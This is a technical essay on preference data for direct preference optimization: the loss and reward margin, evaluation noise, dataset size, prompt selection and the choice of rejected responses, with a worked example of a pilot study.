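# Preference data for direct preference optimization: how much to use, which pairs to keep, and what predicts the result

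## What preference pairs are and how DPO learns from them

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between answers, making the better of two answers more likely relative to the worse one. Developers usually apply it after pretraining, where the model learns to predict ordinary text, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where it learns to imitate example answers to instructions. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler route to the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first fits a reward model (a separate model that scores responses) to people's comparisons, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. DPO skips both steps and runs ordinary gradient descent on a fixed dataset of comparisons.

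That convenience has kept DPO in use. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B among the models that used DPO or a variant of it, and reports that reinforcement learning still does slightly better in controlled comparisons. Lambert also holds that the choice of DPO variant matters far less than the starting model and the data. If he is right, the main decisions left after choosing a starting model are how many pairs to use, which prompts to include, which models should supply the responses, and which pairs to discard.

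### One pair, and where pairs come from

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, the better one marked chosen and the worse one marked rejected. In an example from Lambert, the prompt asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. The chosen poem opens "Golden swimmer, circling slow, Gleaming scales in water's glow." The rejected one opens "In circles bright, the goldfish glides," which breaks the rule. GPT-4.5-Preview wrote both poems, the first from a request that included the rule and the second from the same request without it. The prompt in the finished pair must include the rule, because otherwise the only reason to reject the second poem would be that Lambert thinks it is weaker.

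The labels are relative, so a model can learn from a pair of responses to a mathematics question even if both are wrong, as long as one is less wrong than the other.

People labeled the early datasets. The Anthropic Helpful and Harmless set, which Rafailov and colleagues used, contains 170,000 dialogues between a person and an assistant. Each ends with two responses and a label for the one the person preferred. Such labels are expensive. Lambert calls a contract of about $500,000 small and notes that many teams skip human labels altogether.

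The usual substitute is an LLM judge, a language model that rates or compares responses. For each prompt, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in the open and fully documented training recipe *Tülu 3*, drew four models at random from a pool and had each write a response. GPT-4o then rated every response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest mean rating became the chosen one, and a random pick from those with a lower mean became the rejected one. A reward model can replace the judge, since it also scores each response. In some domains, such as arithmetic, a program can pick the chosen response by checking which answer is correct.

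All of these methods produce a binary label, which doesn't record how much better the preferred response is. Under the Tülu 3 procedure, a pair with mean ratings of 5 and 1 gets the same label as a pair with mean ratings of 4.5 and 4.25. The standard DPO loss does not use the difference between the two ratings, called the score gap.

### The loss and the implicit reward margin

DPO starts from the same objective as RLHF: find the model that earns the highest expected reward, minus a penalty for drifting from where it began. The penalty is a coefficient β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. This problem has an exact solution:

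$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here x is the prompt, y a response, r(x, y) its reward, and π_ref the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

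Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless. But DPO also assumes the Bradley–Terry model of choice, under which the probability that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a pair of log-ratios that any language model can compute about itself. Their scaled difference is the implicit reward margin:

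$$m=\beta\left[u(y_c)-u(y_r)\right],\qquad u(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here u(y) is the log-ratio of a response y, and π_θ is the model in training, with weights θ; y_c is the chosen response and y_r the rejected one. The margin measures how much more the model has raised the chosen response than the rejected one, relative to the reference model. The DPO loss on one pair is

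$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(m),\qquad \sigma(m)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

and training minimizes its average over the dataset.

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 and lowered that of the rejected one by 5. The gap between the two shifts is 10, so the margin is 0.1 × 10 = 1. Reaching a margin of 3 takes a gap of 30 at the same β, but only 6 at β = 0.5. With a larger β, training therefore needs smaller shifts to reach the same margin, and the model stays closer to where it started. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (Feng, Qin and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.1 to 0.5 as the usual range for β.

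Before the first update, the model and its reference are the same, so every pair starts with a margin of 0.

### Which pairs pull on the model

The gradient of the loss pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The same weight, σ(−m), which ranges from 0 to 1, scales both effects. The table gives the loss and this gradient weight at four margins.

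| Implicit reward margin | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

A pair at −2, where the model has moved against the label, carries about nineteen times the weight of a pair at 3. The size of the update also depends on β and on the two responses. Rafailov and colleagues argue that a naive version of the method without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

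The weight on a pair is higher when the reward estimate is wrong, but "wrong" here means that the estimate disagrees with the label, and the loss has no information about whether the label is correct. A correctly labelled pair with a margin of 2 has a weight of 0.119. If an annotator had swapped the labels, the same model would have a margin of −2 on that pair and the weight would be 0.881, more than seven times as large. If training continues until the model fits the bad label, the margin rises, the weight falls toward zero, and the pair's margin no longer distinguishes it from an easy, correctly labelled pair. A very negative margin can therefore indicate either a labelling mistake or a hard, useful example, which complicates pruning by margin. Once most pairs have large positive margins, the few that the model still disagrees with dominate the remaining learning, which favours overfitting.

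The margin can also grow while the chosen response becomes less likely. If the chosen response's log-probability falls by 5 and the rejected one's falls by 15, the margin at β = 0.1 is 1, the same as in the earlier example where the chosen response's log-probability rose. Lambert says that both typically fall in practice with DPO, and that the exact impact of this is not well known.

In a theoretical analysis, Feng and colleagues write the loss in terms of two ratios, the chosen response's probability over its reference value and the same for the rejected response. They show that the size of the gradient on the first ratio, divided by that on the second, equals the second ratio over the first. Once training has raised the first ratio above the second, the result is below 1, so the loss reduces the rejected response's probability faster than it increases the chosen one's. The algebra is right,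 but this asymmetry depends on measuring in probabilities. In log-probabilities, the quantities in the gradient above, the gradients on the two responses are equal and opposite at every margin. The analysis includes no experiments, and it treats the two probabilities as free variables, although in a real network both depend on the same weights. It can't by itself explain why both probabilities fall.

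A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so a long response can move the margin more than a short one simply because of its length. Length-normalized DPO divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens before taking the difference, so it needs a larger β (the Tülu 3 models used 5).

### How researchers score the result

Researchers compare datasets by downstream performance, meaning benchmark scores and win rates after training, because neither the loss nor the margin measures how good the model's own answers are.

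The most direct measure is the win rate against the SFT model that DPO training started from. Both models answer the same prompts, a judge compares each pair of answers, and the win rate is the share that the DPO model wins. A win rate of 50% means the judge detected no overall improvement from the training. The judge is almost always a language model, and its instructions can change which model wins. When Rafailov and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments of summaries with people's, people preferred DPO's summaries to those of a reinforcement-learning baseline 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 54% of the time when its instructions also asked which summary was more concise, and 47% of the time when they didn't. Still, on individual DPO comparisons GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other (67% with the conciseness prompt, against 65%).

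AlpacaEval uses a GPT-4 Turbo judge to compare a model's answers to 805 fixed instructions with answers from GPT-4 Turbo. The judge is known to favor long answers, and *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect. One GPT-4 Turbo model had a win rate of 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. To correct for this, the paper fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the model's identity, the difference in length between the two answers, and the difficulty of the instruction. It then removes the length term and recomputes the win rate. With this correction, the same two prompts gave 41.9% and 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with only 38 models to compare, the improvement had a p-value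 of 0.07.

AlpacaEval's correction for length is only partial. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes a Llama 3 8B model whose length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% as the researchers changed the length they requested. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points to a cause in the regression, which can estimate the effect of length only if the model has produced both long and short answers. AlpacaEval does not check that it has. The estimate is least reliable for a model that preference training such as DPO has made uniformly wordy.

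Two other chat benchmarks are common in the literature. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, and GPT-4 scores the answers out of ten. Arena-Hard uses 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena users and measures a model's win rate against a fixed GPT-4 model. IFEval instead uses prompts with requirements that a program can check, like the letter g requirement in the goldfish poem, and the score is the share of prompts whose requirements the answer meets.

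The Tülu 3 development suite averages twelve scores covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code, instruction following, chat and safety. Averaging guards against tuning to one judge, but gains on some benchmarks can hide losses on others. In the 405-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, Lambert and colleagues found that DPO raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval score from 30.4 to 49.8 but lowered the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 63.4 to 59.9. The average, including safety, rose by 2.1 points.

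### How much of a difference is noise

A win rate is a proportion, and a proportion measured on n prompts has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). Near 50%, that comes to about 1.8 percentage points on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts and about 5.6 points on 80. A 95% interval is roughly twice as wide in each direction, so a win rate of 55% on 80 prompts is compatible with no improvement at all, and even with a moderate loss. (AlpacaEval averages the judge's probabilities instead of counting wins, which makes its true error somewhat smaller.)

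That formula covers the noise from which prompts the benchmark happens to contain, but sampling the answers adds more. Lambert reproduces measurements from the Olmo 3 project, which ran 14 models three times each on the same benchmarks. The standard deviation between runs was 1.24 points on AlpacaEval and 0.88 on IFEval, but only 0.22 on the knowledge test MMLU. Averaging over repeated evaluations reduces this noise.

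The result also depends on the training seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the order in which the pairs arrive. A different seed produces a different model, so even a perfect measurement of one model doesn't show what the same dataset would have produced on another run. The Tülu 3 team trained its 70-billion-parameter SFT model with three seeds and got suite averages of 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6. With five seeds at 8 billion parameters, the averages stayed between 59.8 and 60.1. Those were SFT runs and the spread under DPO could differ, but the larger model's 2.6-point range is wider than many gaps that researchers attribute to data or method.

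The team supports length normalization with results from an early 8B checkpoint. The best length-normalized run averaged 57.3, against 55.2 for plain DPO and 55.7 for the SFT model before preference training. But that run was the best of six length-normalized settings, the worst of which scored 46.8, and the team ran plain DPO only once.

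## Deciding how many preference pairs to use

Since late 2024, teams with open recipes have mostly run DPO on between 130,000 and 330,000 preference pairs, but few experiments support that range. When researchers varied dataset size, more pairs usually helped, but the gain from each doubling was small, often no larger than the measurement noise. A bigger dataset also usually means more training steps, so the gain may come from the extra steps rather than the extra data.

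### Up to 67,000 pairs

Bernardelle and Demartini (2024), in *Optimizing LLMs with Direct Preferences*, pooled three public datasets: 7,560 pairs with conversational prompts, 12,900 question-answering pairs derived from OpenOrca, and 63,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated responses from many models. They set aside a fifth of the pool, which left 67,248 pairs for training. They then trained OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter chat model, on random subsets of 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of those pairs. Using three random seeds gave 15 models. On MT-Bench, a judge compared each model's answers with the starting model's, and the score was the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

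The gain generally grew with the amount of data, though it dipped at 60% before rising again. It peaked at 19.1 points and averaged 15.35 over the five sizes. Training on one source at a time gave much smaller average gains of 4.9 points for the conversational pairs, 3.9 for OpenOrca and 7.6 for UltraFeedback.

The mean of three runs with different seeds has a standard error of 0.58 standard deviations. Because the standard deviation is itself estimated from only three values, a 95% interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations in each direction. Two sizes have to differ by roughly 2.3 standard deviations before the gap can be distinguished from variation between seeds. The threshold should be higher for a dip that nobody predicted and that appeared at one of five sizes.

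Bernardelle and Demartini report that two of their three runs moved together (correlation 0.94, p = 0.006), while the third diverged in the middle of the range. They conclude that it matters which pairs a subset contains. That may well be true, but the p-value fits six data points better than five, which would give about 0.02. The sixth point is probably the shared start at 0% of the data, where every curve is zero by construction. They also picked the two most similar runs after seeing all three. At 100% of the data, every seed has the same training pairs, so any spread there has some other cause.

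Running more seeds wouldn't remove the noise that comes from MT-Bench having only 80 questions. If half the comparisons end in ties, the win rate minus the loss rate has a standard error between 5.5 and 8 percentage points, depending on how independent the two turns of each question are. Some of that error cancels when every model is tested on the same questions, but the ordering of the three single sources is still weak evidence of which source is best.

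The gap between the pool and UltraFeedback alone is larger, at almost 8 points. Size can't explain much of it, because the pool supplied only about 1.3 times as many pairs, averaged over the five fractions. Variety may help, but three quarters of the pool is UltraFeedback, so the other quarter would need to have doubled the gain. That would be a surprisingly large effect, and I would not plan a budget around it.

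### Separating the pairs from the training steps

With a fixed number of passes over the data, a model that gets five times as many pairs also gets five times as many updates. *LIONs* (Yu, Wu et al., 2024) varied the number of pairs and the number of updates separately. It started from Gemma-2b, a two-billion-parameter model, after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and drew random sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 pairs from a mixture of 264,000. For each set, it varied only the training length, keeping β at 0.1, the learning rate at 5 × 10⁻⁷ and the batch size at 128. The main chat score was the win rate on Arena-Hard against GPT-3.5 Turbo, judged by GPT-4o. The SFT model scored 8.8.

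| Pairs | Compute (10¹⁸ operations) | Win rate (%) | Held-out loss | Held-out margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 9.3 | 0.694 | −0.004 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 10.7 | 0.633 | 0.208 |
| 10,000 | 18 | 13.2 | 1.330 | 0.785 |
| 100,000 | 6.2 | 11.1 | 0.639 | 0.397 |
| 100,000 | 31 | 14.8 | 0.651 | 0.538 |

The run on 1,000 pairs provides almost no evidence about how much a model can learn from that many. One pass over them takes eight updates, and the loss on unseen pairs equals its value at a margin of zero, so the model had barely changed.

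Compute mattered a great deal in the other rows. The 10,000-pair set with long training beat the 100,000-pair set with short training, 13.2 to 11.1. Given enough compute, the larger set scored 14.8, even though the model saw each pair about a sixth as often as it did with the smaller set. Yu and colleagues conclude that performance plateaus quickly at a fixed dataset size, and that more data raises that plateau.

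The evidence for the second half of that is thin. Going from 13.2 to 14.8 took ten times the data, or 3.3 doublings, which works out at about half a point per doubling. The standard error of one such win rate on 500 prompts is about 1.6 points. An average over knowledge and reasoning tests moved the same way, from 54.67 for the SFT model to 55.31 with 10,000 pairs and 55.96 with 100,000. (The 100,000 random pairs also beat every 10,000-pair selection the team tried.)

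### Sizes in published recipes

Lambert and colleagues tested larger datasets. They ran most of their data experiments on the 8B Tülu 3 model, built on Llama 3.1 8B, and judged them by the average score on the development suite. Adding pairs with new prompts noticeably raised several benchmark scores, but adding pairs with the same prompts brought no improvement on average. They settled on 271,409 pairs for the 8B model and 334,302 for the 70B model.

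The team left 82,783 available pairs out of the 8B mix. Their prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and had not been used in SFT. In one mixing experiment, adding unused WildChat prompts lowered the average from 62.27 to 61.55. The difference is small and comes from single runs, but it gave the team no reason to train for longer on the extra pairs.

Compared with training on UltraFeedback alone, the final mixes raised the average by 1.8 points at 8B and 3.3 points at 70B. UltraFeedback has about 64,000 prompts, so the mixes are a little over two doublings larger. Their content also differs, so size doesn't explain the whole gain. If it did, each doubling would be worth about 0.9 points at 8B and 1.4 at 70B. Lambert and colleagues suspect that the 70B model gained more because models weaker than it wrote most of UltraFeedback's responses.

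Later recipes used a similar number of pairs or fewer. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open models, used 200,000 pairs for its reasoning models. It swept dataset size together with learning rate because early stopping had proved important. In a one-epoch run, using fewer pairs also stops training earlier, so a sweep like this finds a good stopping point but doesn't show whether the extra pairs or the extra updates hurt the result.

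The team used about 260,000 pairs for the Instruct models, which answer without a long reasoning trace. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 of these pairs set a strong model's response against a weak model's, 125,000 were judged by a GPT model, and 10,000 were multi-turn conversations. The round numbers suggest a coarse search over dataset sizes.

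Two later projects used fewer pairs. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) followed the Olmo 3 procedure with 150,000 pairs, after SFT on 2.1 million examples. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) rebuilt the preference data for a one-billion-parameter model and trained for 1,000 steps of 128 pairs, or at most 128,000 different pairs.

| Recipe | Year | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
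| Tülu 3 8B (Lambert and colleagues) | 2024 | 271,409 |
| Tülu 3 70B (Lambert and colleagues) | 2024 | 334,302 |
| Olmo 3 Think (*Olmo 3*) | 2025 | 200,000 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct (*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*) | 2025 | about 260,000 |
| *Alignment Pretraining* | 2026 | 150,000 |
| *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* | 2026 | at most 128,000 |

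These numbers are weaker evidence for any particular size than they seem, because several of the recipes share data and methods and so are not independent.

### When other choices outweigh size

The Tülu 3 team compared its final 70B mix with a smaller mix of four sources at several learning rates. The smaller mix scored higher at 5 × 10⁻⁷ (72.74 vs. 71.14), but the final mix scored higher at 2 × 10⁻⁷ (74.35 vs. 71.17). A team that had tried only the higher rate would have concluded that the extra data lowered the score.

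Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained Qwen3 models of five sizes over a grid of learning rates and values of β to measure how much such choices affect the result. At four billion parameters, the best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart, which means the better model wins about 84.5% of the time. DPO's whole improvement over the SFT model was 176 points, and the worst settings left the model below where it started. The best settings for one preference dataset did not carry over reliably to another. Yu and colleagues found, however, that the best β stayed roughly constant as they drew larger samples from a single mixture, so β probably needs less retuning than the learning rate in an experiment that varies dataset size.

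Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, offer a more extreme case. They trained the same seven-billion-parameter SFT model on three preference sets and compared each result with the SFT model side by side:

- About 200,000 pairs, with responses that mostly came from other models, gave a 57% win share after one epoch.
- About 380,000 pairs, which they had filtered to keep responses that their own model found likely, gave 64% after two epochs.
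- About 11,000 pairs, with responses from the SFT model itself and labels on which three annotators agreed, gave 64% after six epochs.

The smallest set, with 11,000 pairs, tied with one about 35 times its size and was the only one of the three that made no task type worse. The number of pairs alone therefore can't predict the result. The comparison doesn't establish that 11,000 good pairs are enough, because the source of the responses, the labelling, the number of epochs and, for the largest set, the learning rate also changed, and their effects can't be separated from the effect of size.

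### Why a curve flattens

A flat stretch in a learning curve can have at least three causes, and they call for different remedies.

The new pairs may be redundant, because pairs that already have large margins barely change the model. A team can check by training on half of its pairs and computing the margins on the other half. If most of those margins are well above zero, more pairs of the same kind will change little, and the money is better spent on new kinds of prompts.

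Low margins are harder to interpret because the labels may be unpredictable. In the LIONs experiments, the 2B model trained longest on 100,000 pairs matched 65.5% of held-out labels, while a 34B reward model matched only 67.7% of the labels in the team's 264,000-pair mixture. The figures come from different sets of pairs, but they suggest that the 2B model had little left to learn from labels of that kind.

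**The smallest runs may have had too few optimizer steps.** At a batch size of 128, one epoch takes 78 updates on 10,000 pairs and 781 on 100,000. A model that needs several hundred updates will improve steeply as the dataset grows and then level off, even if every pair carries the same information. Training the smaller sets for more epochs, until they have had as many updates as the largest, corrects for this. If they catch up, the extra pairs helped only by adding updates. If they peak early and then decline, the model has begun to overfit, and the larger set provides a benefit that repeating the smaller sets can't.

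**The benchmark may be near its ceiling.** The 32B Olmo 3 Instruct model scored 87.7 on IFEval before DPO and 87.3 after, but its score on IFBench, a harder test of the same skill, rose from 29.7 to 36.3. A plot of IFEval score against the number of pairs would have been flat from the first point. Win rates also compress gains near the top, since no model can win more than 100% of comparisons. Moving from 90% to 95% takes about 130 Elo points, compared with 70 for moving from 50% to 60%, so it helps to convert win rates to Elo before comparing gains from different starting points.

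### What sampling theory predicts

If the labels are independent draws from the Bradley–Terry model and the reward depends on a fixed number of parameters, d, the error in estimating those parameters from n pairs shrinks in proportion to √(d/n). Doubling the data then cuts the error by 29%. If the shortfall on a benchmark is proportional to that error, each doubling yields about 0.71 times the gain of the one before.

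This predicts the shape of the curve but not its scale, because nobody knows the effective d of a language model under DPO, and the link between estimation error and benchmark points is an assumption. Some error also doesn't shrink as n grows. If a dataset contains no responses like the ones the model writes, more pairs from the same source will not correct the model's mistakes, which may be part of why Kutalev and Markoff's 11,000 pairs did so well.

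The usual alternative is a straight line against the logarithm of the dataset size, which assumes that every doubling brings the same gain. That can't continue forever, but over a few doublings the two shapes are hard to tell apart.

### Reading the gain per doubling from a pilot

Suppose a team has 80,000 pairs and must decide whether to pay for 240,000 more. It trains on 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 pairs with three seeds each, and measures the win rate against the SFT model on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. Say the averages are 52%, 57% and 61%. (The numbers are invented.)

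Going from 5,000 to 80,000 pairs takes four doublings, so the gain per doubling is (61 − 52) / 4 = 2.25 points. The middle point has no effect on the slope when the sizes are evenly spaced in doublings.

Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.75 points from the choice of prompts. If the seeds differ with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, averaging three of them adds an error of 0.7, and the two errors combine to about 1.9 points. Measured in doublings from the middle size, the three sizes are at −2, 0 and 2, and the squares of these distances sum to 8. The standard error of the slope is therefore 1.9/√8, or 0.67, and the 95% interval for the gain per doubling runs from about 0.9 to 3.6 points. The true interval is probably narrower, because all the models answer the same prompts and some of the error cancels. Resampling the prompts and recomputing the slope each time would measure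 it directly.

Spacing the dataset sizes more widely makes the slope estimate more precise. If the team had used 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 pairs, the squares would add up to 2 and the error of the slope would double to 1.34, so a slope of 2.25 would be compatible with no gain. The wider pilot trains on 105,000 pairs per seed instead of 70,000, which is worth it to halve the error.

The middle point is there to show whether the curve bends. Here the second step is one point smaller than the first (4 points against 5), but the error on that difference is about 4.7 points, so the pilot can't distinguish a straight line from the square-root curve. The choice matters a lot for the decision:

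| Curve fitted to the pilot | Win rate at 80,000 | Win rate at 320,000 | Gain from 240,000 more pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same gain from every doubling | 61.2% | 65.7% | 4.5 points |
| Error shrinking as 1/√n | 60.6% | 62.0% | 1.5 points |

On the square-root curve, the win rate never passes 63.5%, however much data the team buys.

If a gain of 4.5 points would justify the cost but a gain of 1.5 would not, the team should buy 80,000 pairs first and test again. The two curves predict 63.4% and 61.4% at 160,000 pairs, a gap about as large as the error on one measurement, so the team should also use more test prompts. Using four times as many would reduce the total error from 1.9 points to about 1.1, and running a judge on the 2,400 extra prompts costs far less than labelling tens of thousands of pairs.

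In the pilot, the team should train for more epochs on the small sets, because at a batch size of 128, one epoch takes 39 updates on 5,000 pairs and 625 on 80,000. It should save checkpoints and choose among them on prompts that it doesn't use for the final score. It should also sweep the learning rate at each size. Mahadik and colleagues found that partial runs can rank settings usefully after 20% to 30% of training, which reduces the compute the sweep needs. They also found that the setting with the lowest validation loss performed, on average, about halfway between the best setting and the worst, so the team should rank its runs by downstream scores.

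## Choosing the prompts

A team that wants more preference pairs can collect new prompts or make more pairs from the prompts it already has. Making more pairs takes almost no extra work once a judge has rated several responses to each prompt, because four rated responses yield up to six pairs. New prompts still worked better in most experiments, although few of those experiments isolated the effect cleanly.

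### New prompts against extra pairs

Lambert and colleagues tested whether adding pairs helps when the prompts stay the same. They used UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 prompts with four responses each, and combined the responses into sets of 64,000, 180,000 and 383,000 pairs. Four responses make six possible pairs, so the largest set held nearly every pair. On average, models trained on the largest set did no better than those trained on the smallest, and scores on DROP (reading comprehension), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and AlpacaEval fell slightly as the number of pairs per prompt grew.

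The extra pairs contained new text, since a single pair uses only two of the four responses. But their labels added little, because the ratings rank the four responses, which determines all six comparisons.

If each set got one epoch, the largest got six times as many updates as the smallest, and too many updates can hurt. When the same team trained its best length-normalized run on UltraFeedback for three epochs instead of one, the average fell from 57.3 to 53.4. Overtraining may therefore have cancelled out some benefit from the extra pairs. Still, the test shows that a team can't expect six times the pairs to help if it doesn't change the training recipe.

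Some sampling theory suggests why the gain would be small. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the variance of an average estimated from T responses, with M responses to each prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{M\,V_{\text{between}}+V_{\text{within}}}{T}$$

V_between is the variance between prompts, and V_within is the variance among responses to the same prompt. For a fixed budget T, the error is smallest at M = 1, which means collecting one response per prompt for as many prompts as possible. The derivation assumes that new prompts cost nothing.

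The formula isn't about DPO, but applying it to pairs instead of responses gives a rough idea of the numbers. If half the variance lies between prompts, 383,000 pairs on 64,000 prompts are equivalent to about 109,000 pairs on separate prompts. If 80% does, they are equivalent to about 77,000. The true figures would be lower, because the six pairs for each prompt are drawn from only four responses and so overlap.

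*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) reached a similar result with a loss that can compare more than two responses at once. The 8B model's win rate over its SFT model was 69.1% with two responses per prompt and 70.2% with four on the same prompts, with a 95% interval of ±1.5 points over three runs. At 70B, with one run each, the win rate fell from 78.7% to 77.1%.

A much smaller experiment agrees, but it is very weak evidence. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, trained GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, to continue Shakespeare's sonnets from their first three lines. The chosen response was always Shakespeare's continuation, and the rejected one came from the model. One training set had 65 pairs from 65 prompts, and another had 325 pairs from the same prompts, with up to five rejected continuations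 for each. They scored the models by how closely the character sequences in their continuations overlapped with Shakespeare's.

The 65 pairs raised the score from 41.46 to 41.74, and the 325 pairs left it at 41.46. Feng and Yang conclude that the larger set over-reinforced a narrow group of prompts. But when they scored a single SFT model 20 times, changing only the sampling seed, the scores ranged from 41.20 to 42.42, with a standard deviation of 0.28. That equals the gap between the two sets' scores, and the development set has only 12 poems. Their loss, as they write it, also omits the reference model.

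Their supervised experiment on a different task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, is more informative. Two epochs on 283,000 examples gave an F1 score (a balance of precision and recall) of 86.2, while 20 epochs on a tenth of the examples gave about 82.9. Both runs processed the same number of examples, counting repeats, so the gain came from having more distinct ones. It is only a guess, though a reasonable one, that this gain carries over to DPO.

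### Sampling more responses to each prompt

Generating more responses per prompt can also help by giving a team more candidates for one good pair. Teams commonly generate five, score them with a reward model, and use the highest-scoring as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) follows this procedure and cites earlier work in which five responses were enough for significant gains.

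In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested more than five responses per prompt. They had four models each answer UltraFeedback prompts between 5 and 200 times, or up to 400 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and trained each model on its own responses, with one pair per prompt. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate was 23.75% before DPO, 31.86% after training on the best and worst of two responses, and 45.23% with the best and worst of five. It rose slightly to 46.88% at 20 responses, then fell to 42.98% at 60 and 42.01% at 400. The training loss kept falling throughout.

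The choice of rejected response caused this. Xiao and colleagues treated the rewards for each prompt's responses as roughly normally distributed, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and picked rejected responses from different points in that distribution. The table shows their results with 400 responses per prompt, where the chosen response was always the highest-scoring one.

| Rejected response | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
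|---|---|
| Lowest of all 400 | 42.01 |
| Nearest to μ − 2σ | 49.09 |
| Nearest to μ − σ | 48.27 |
| Nearest to μ | 48.21 |
| Nearest to μ + σ | 42.32 |
| Nearest to μ + 2σ | 28.42 |

Xiao and colleagues emphasize μ − 2σ, but the three rows from μ − 2σ to μ are too close to tell apart on 805 prompts. The safer reading is that a rejected response should be ordinary or somewhat bad, and the worst of hundreds is a poor choice.

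The paper's explanation is that the expected gap between the highest and lowest rewards grows like 2σ√(2 log n), where n is the number of responses and σ is the standard deviation of their rewards. It argues that the log-sigmoid function saturates when applied to this gap, which leaves little to learn. That argument is flawed because the DPO loss doesn't contain the reward model's scores. A simpler explanation is that the worst of 400 responses is an outlier. The model can quickly learn to avoid it, which lowers the training loss, but learns little about the mistakes it usually makes.

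Their fix uses the lowest-scoring of five random samples as the rejected response and the highest-scoring of all n as the chosen response, which avoids having to estimate the distribution. For a normal distribution, the lowest of five falls on average near μ − 1.2σ, so it approximates μ − σ better than μ − 2σ, but the table suggests that this hardly matters. With this rule, performance rose for all four models as n went from 5 to 200, except for a small drop in Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200.

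Generating 400 responses per prompt instead of five gives a modest gain for the extra compute. At 400 responses, the best-against-μ − 2σ pairing gave 49.1%, compared with the 45.2% that Xiao and colleagues got from five. But the earlier work whose set-up they followed had reported 48.2% with five responses and the same starting model. On that comparison, 80 times as much generation added less than one point. A team with limited compute should probably sample about five responses per prompt and use the rest of its compute on more prompts.

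*DreamBoothDPO* (2025), which uses DPO to teach an image model to draw a particular subject, is a partly contrary case. Cutting the images per prompt from 10 to 4, which leaves 6 candidate pairs instead of 45, substantially reduced the gain. With two rounds of training, however, 1,000 prompts nearly matched 4,000. The task is narrow, so 1,000 prompts may already cover most of it, which is much less likely for a general chat model.

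### Prompts the model saw during SFT

Many teams reuse their SFT prompts in the preference data, so the model has already seen them. Lambert and colleagues compared 100,000 prompts they had used in SFT with unused prompts from the same sources, so the two sets differed mainly in whether the model had trained on them. The unused prompts gave slightly better results. One possible reason is that SFT has already taught the model a good answer to each reused prompt, which leaves DPO less to correct.

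Yet reused prompts account for 133,562 pairs, or 49%, of the final mix for the 8B model, not counting 65,530 pairs whose prompts add a new constraint to instructions from an older SFT mix. The team had chosen its SFT prompts to cover the skills it wanted, so dropping them would have lost that coverage for a small gain in novelty. Its best result came from combining reused and new prompts.

The WildChat prompts went against the general finding. As reported earlier, reused WildChat prompts alone scored 0.7 points higher than reused and unused ones together. But adding only the unused ones to a smaller mix raised its average from 61.59 to 61.76. These effects are small and opposite in sign, so they are hard to tell from noise. The team kept the unused WildChat pairs in the 70B mix, although it had left them out of the 8B one.

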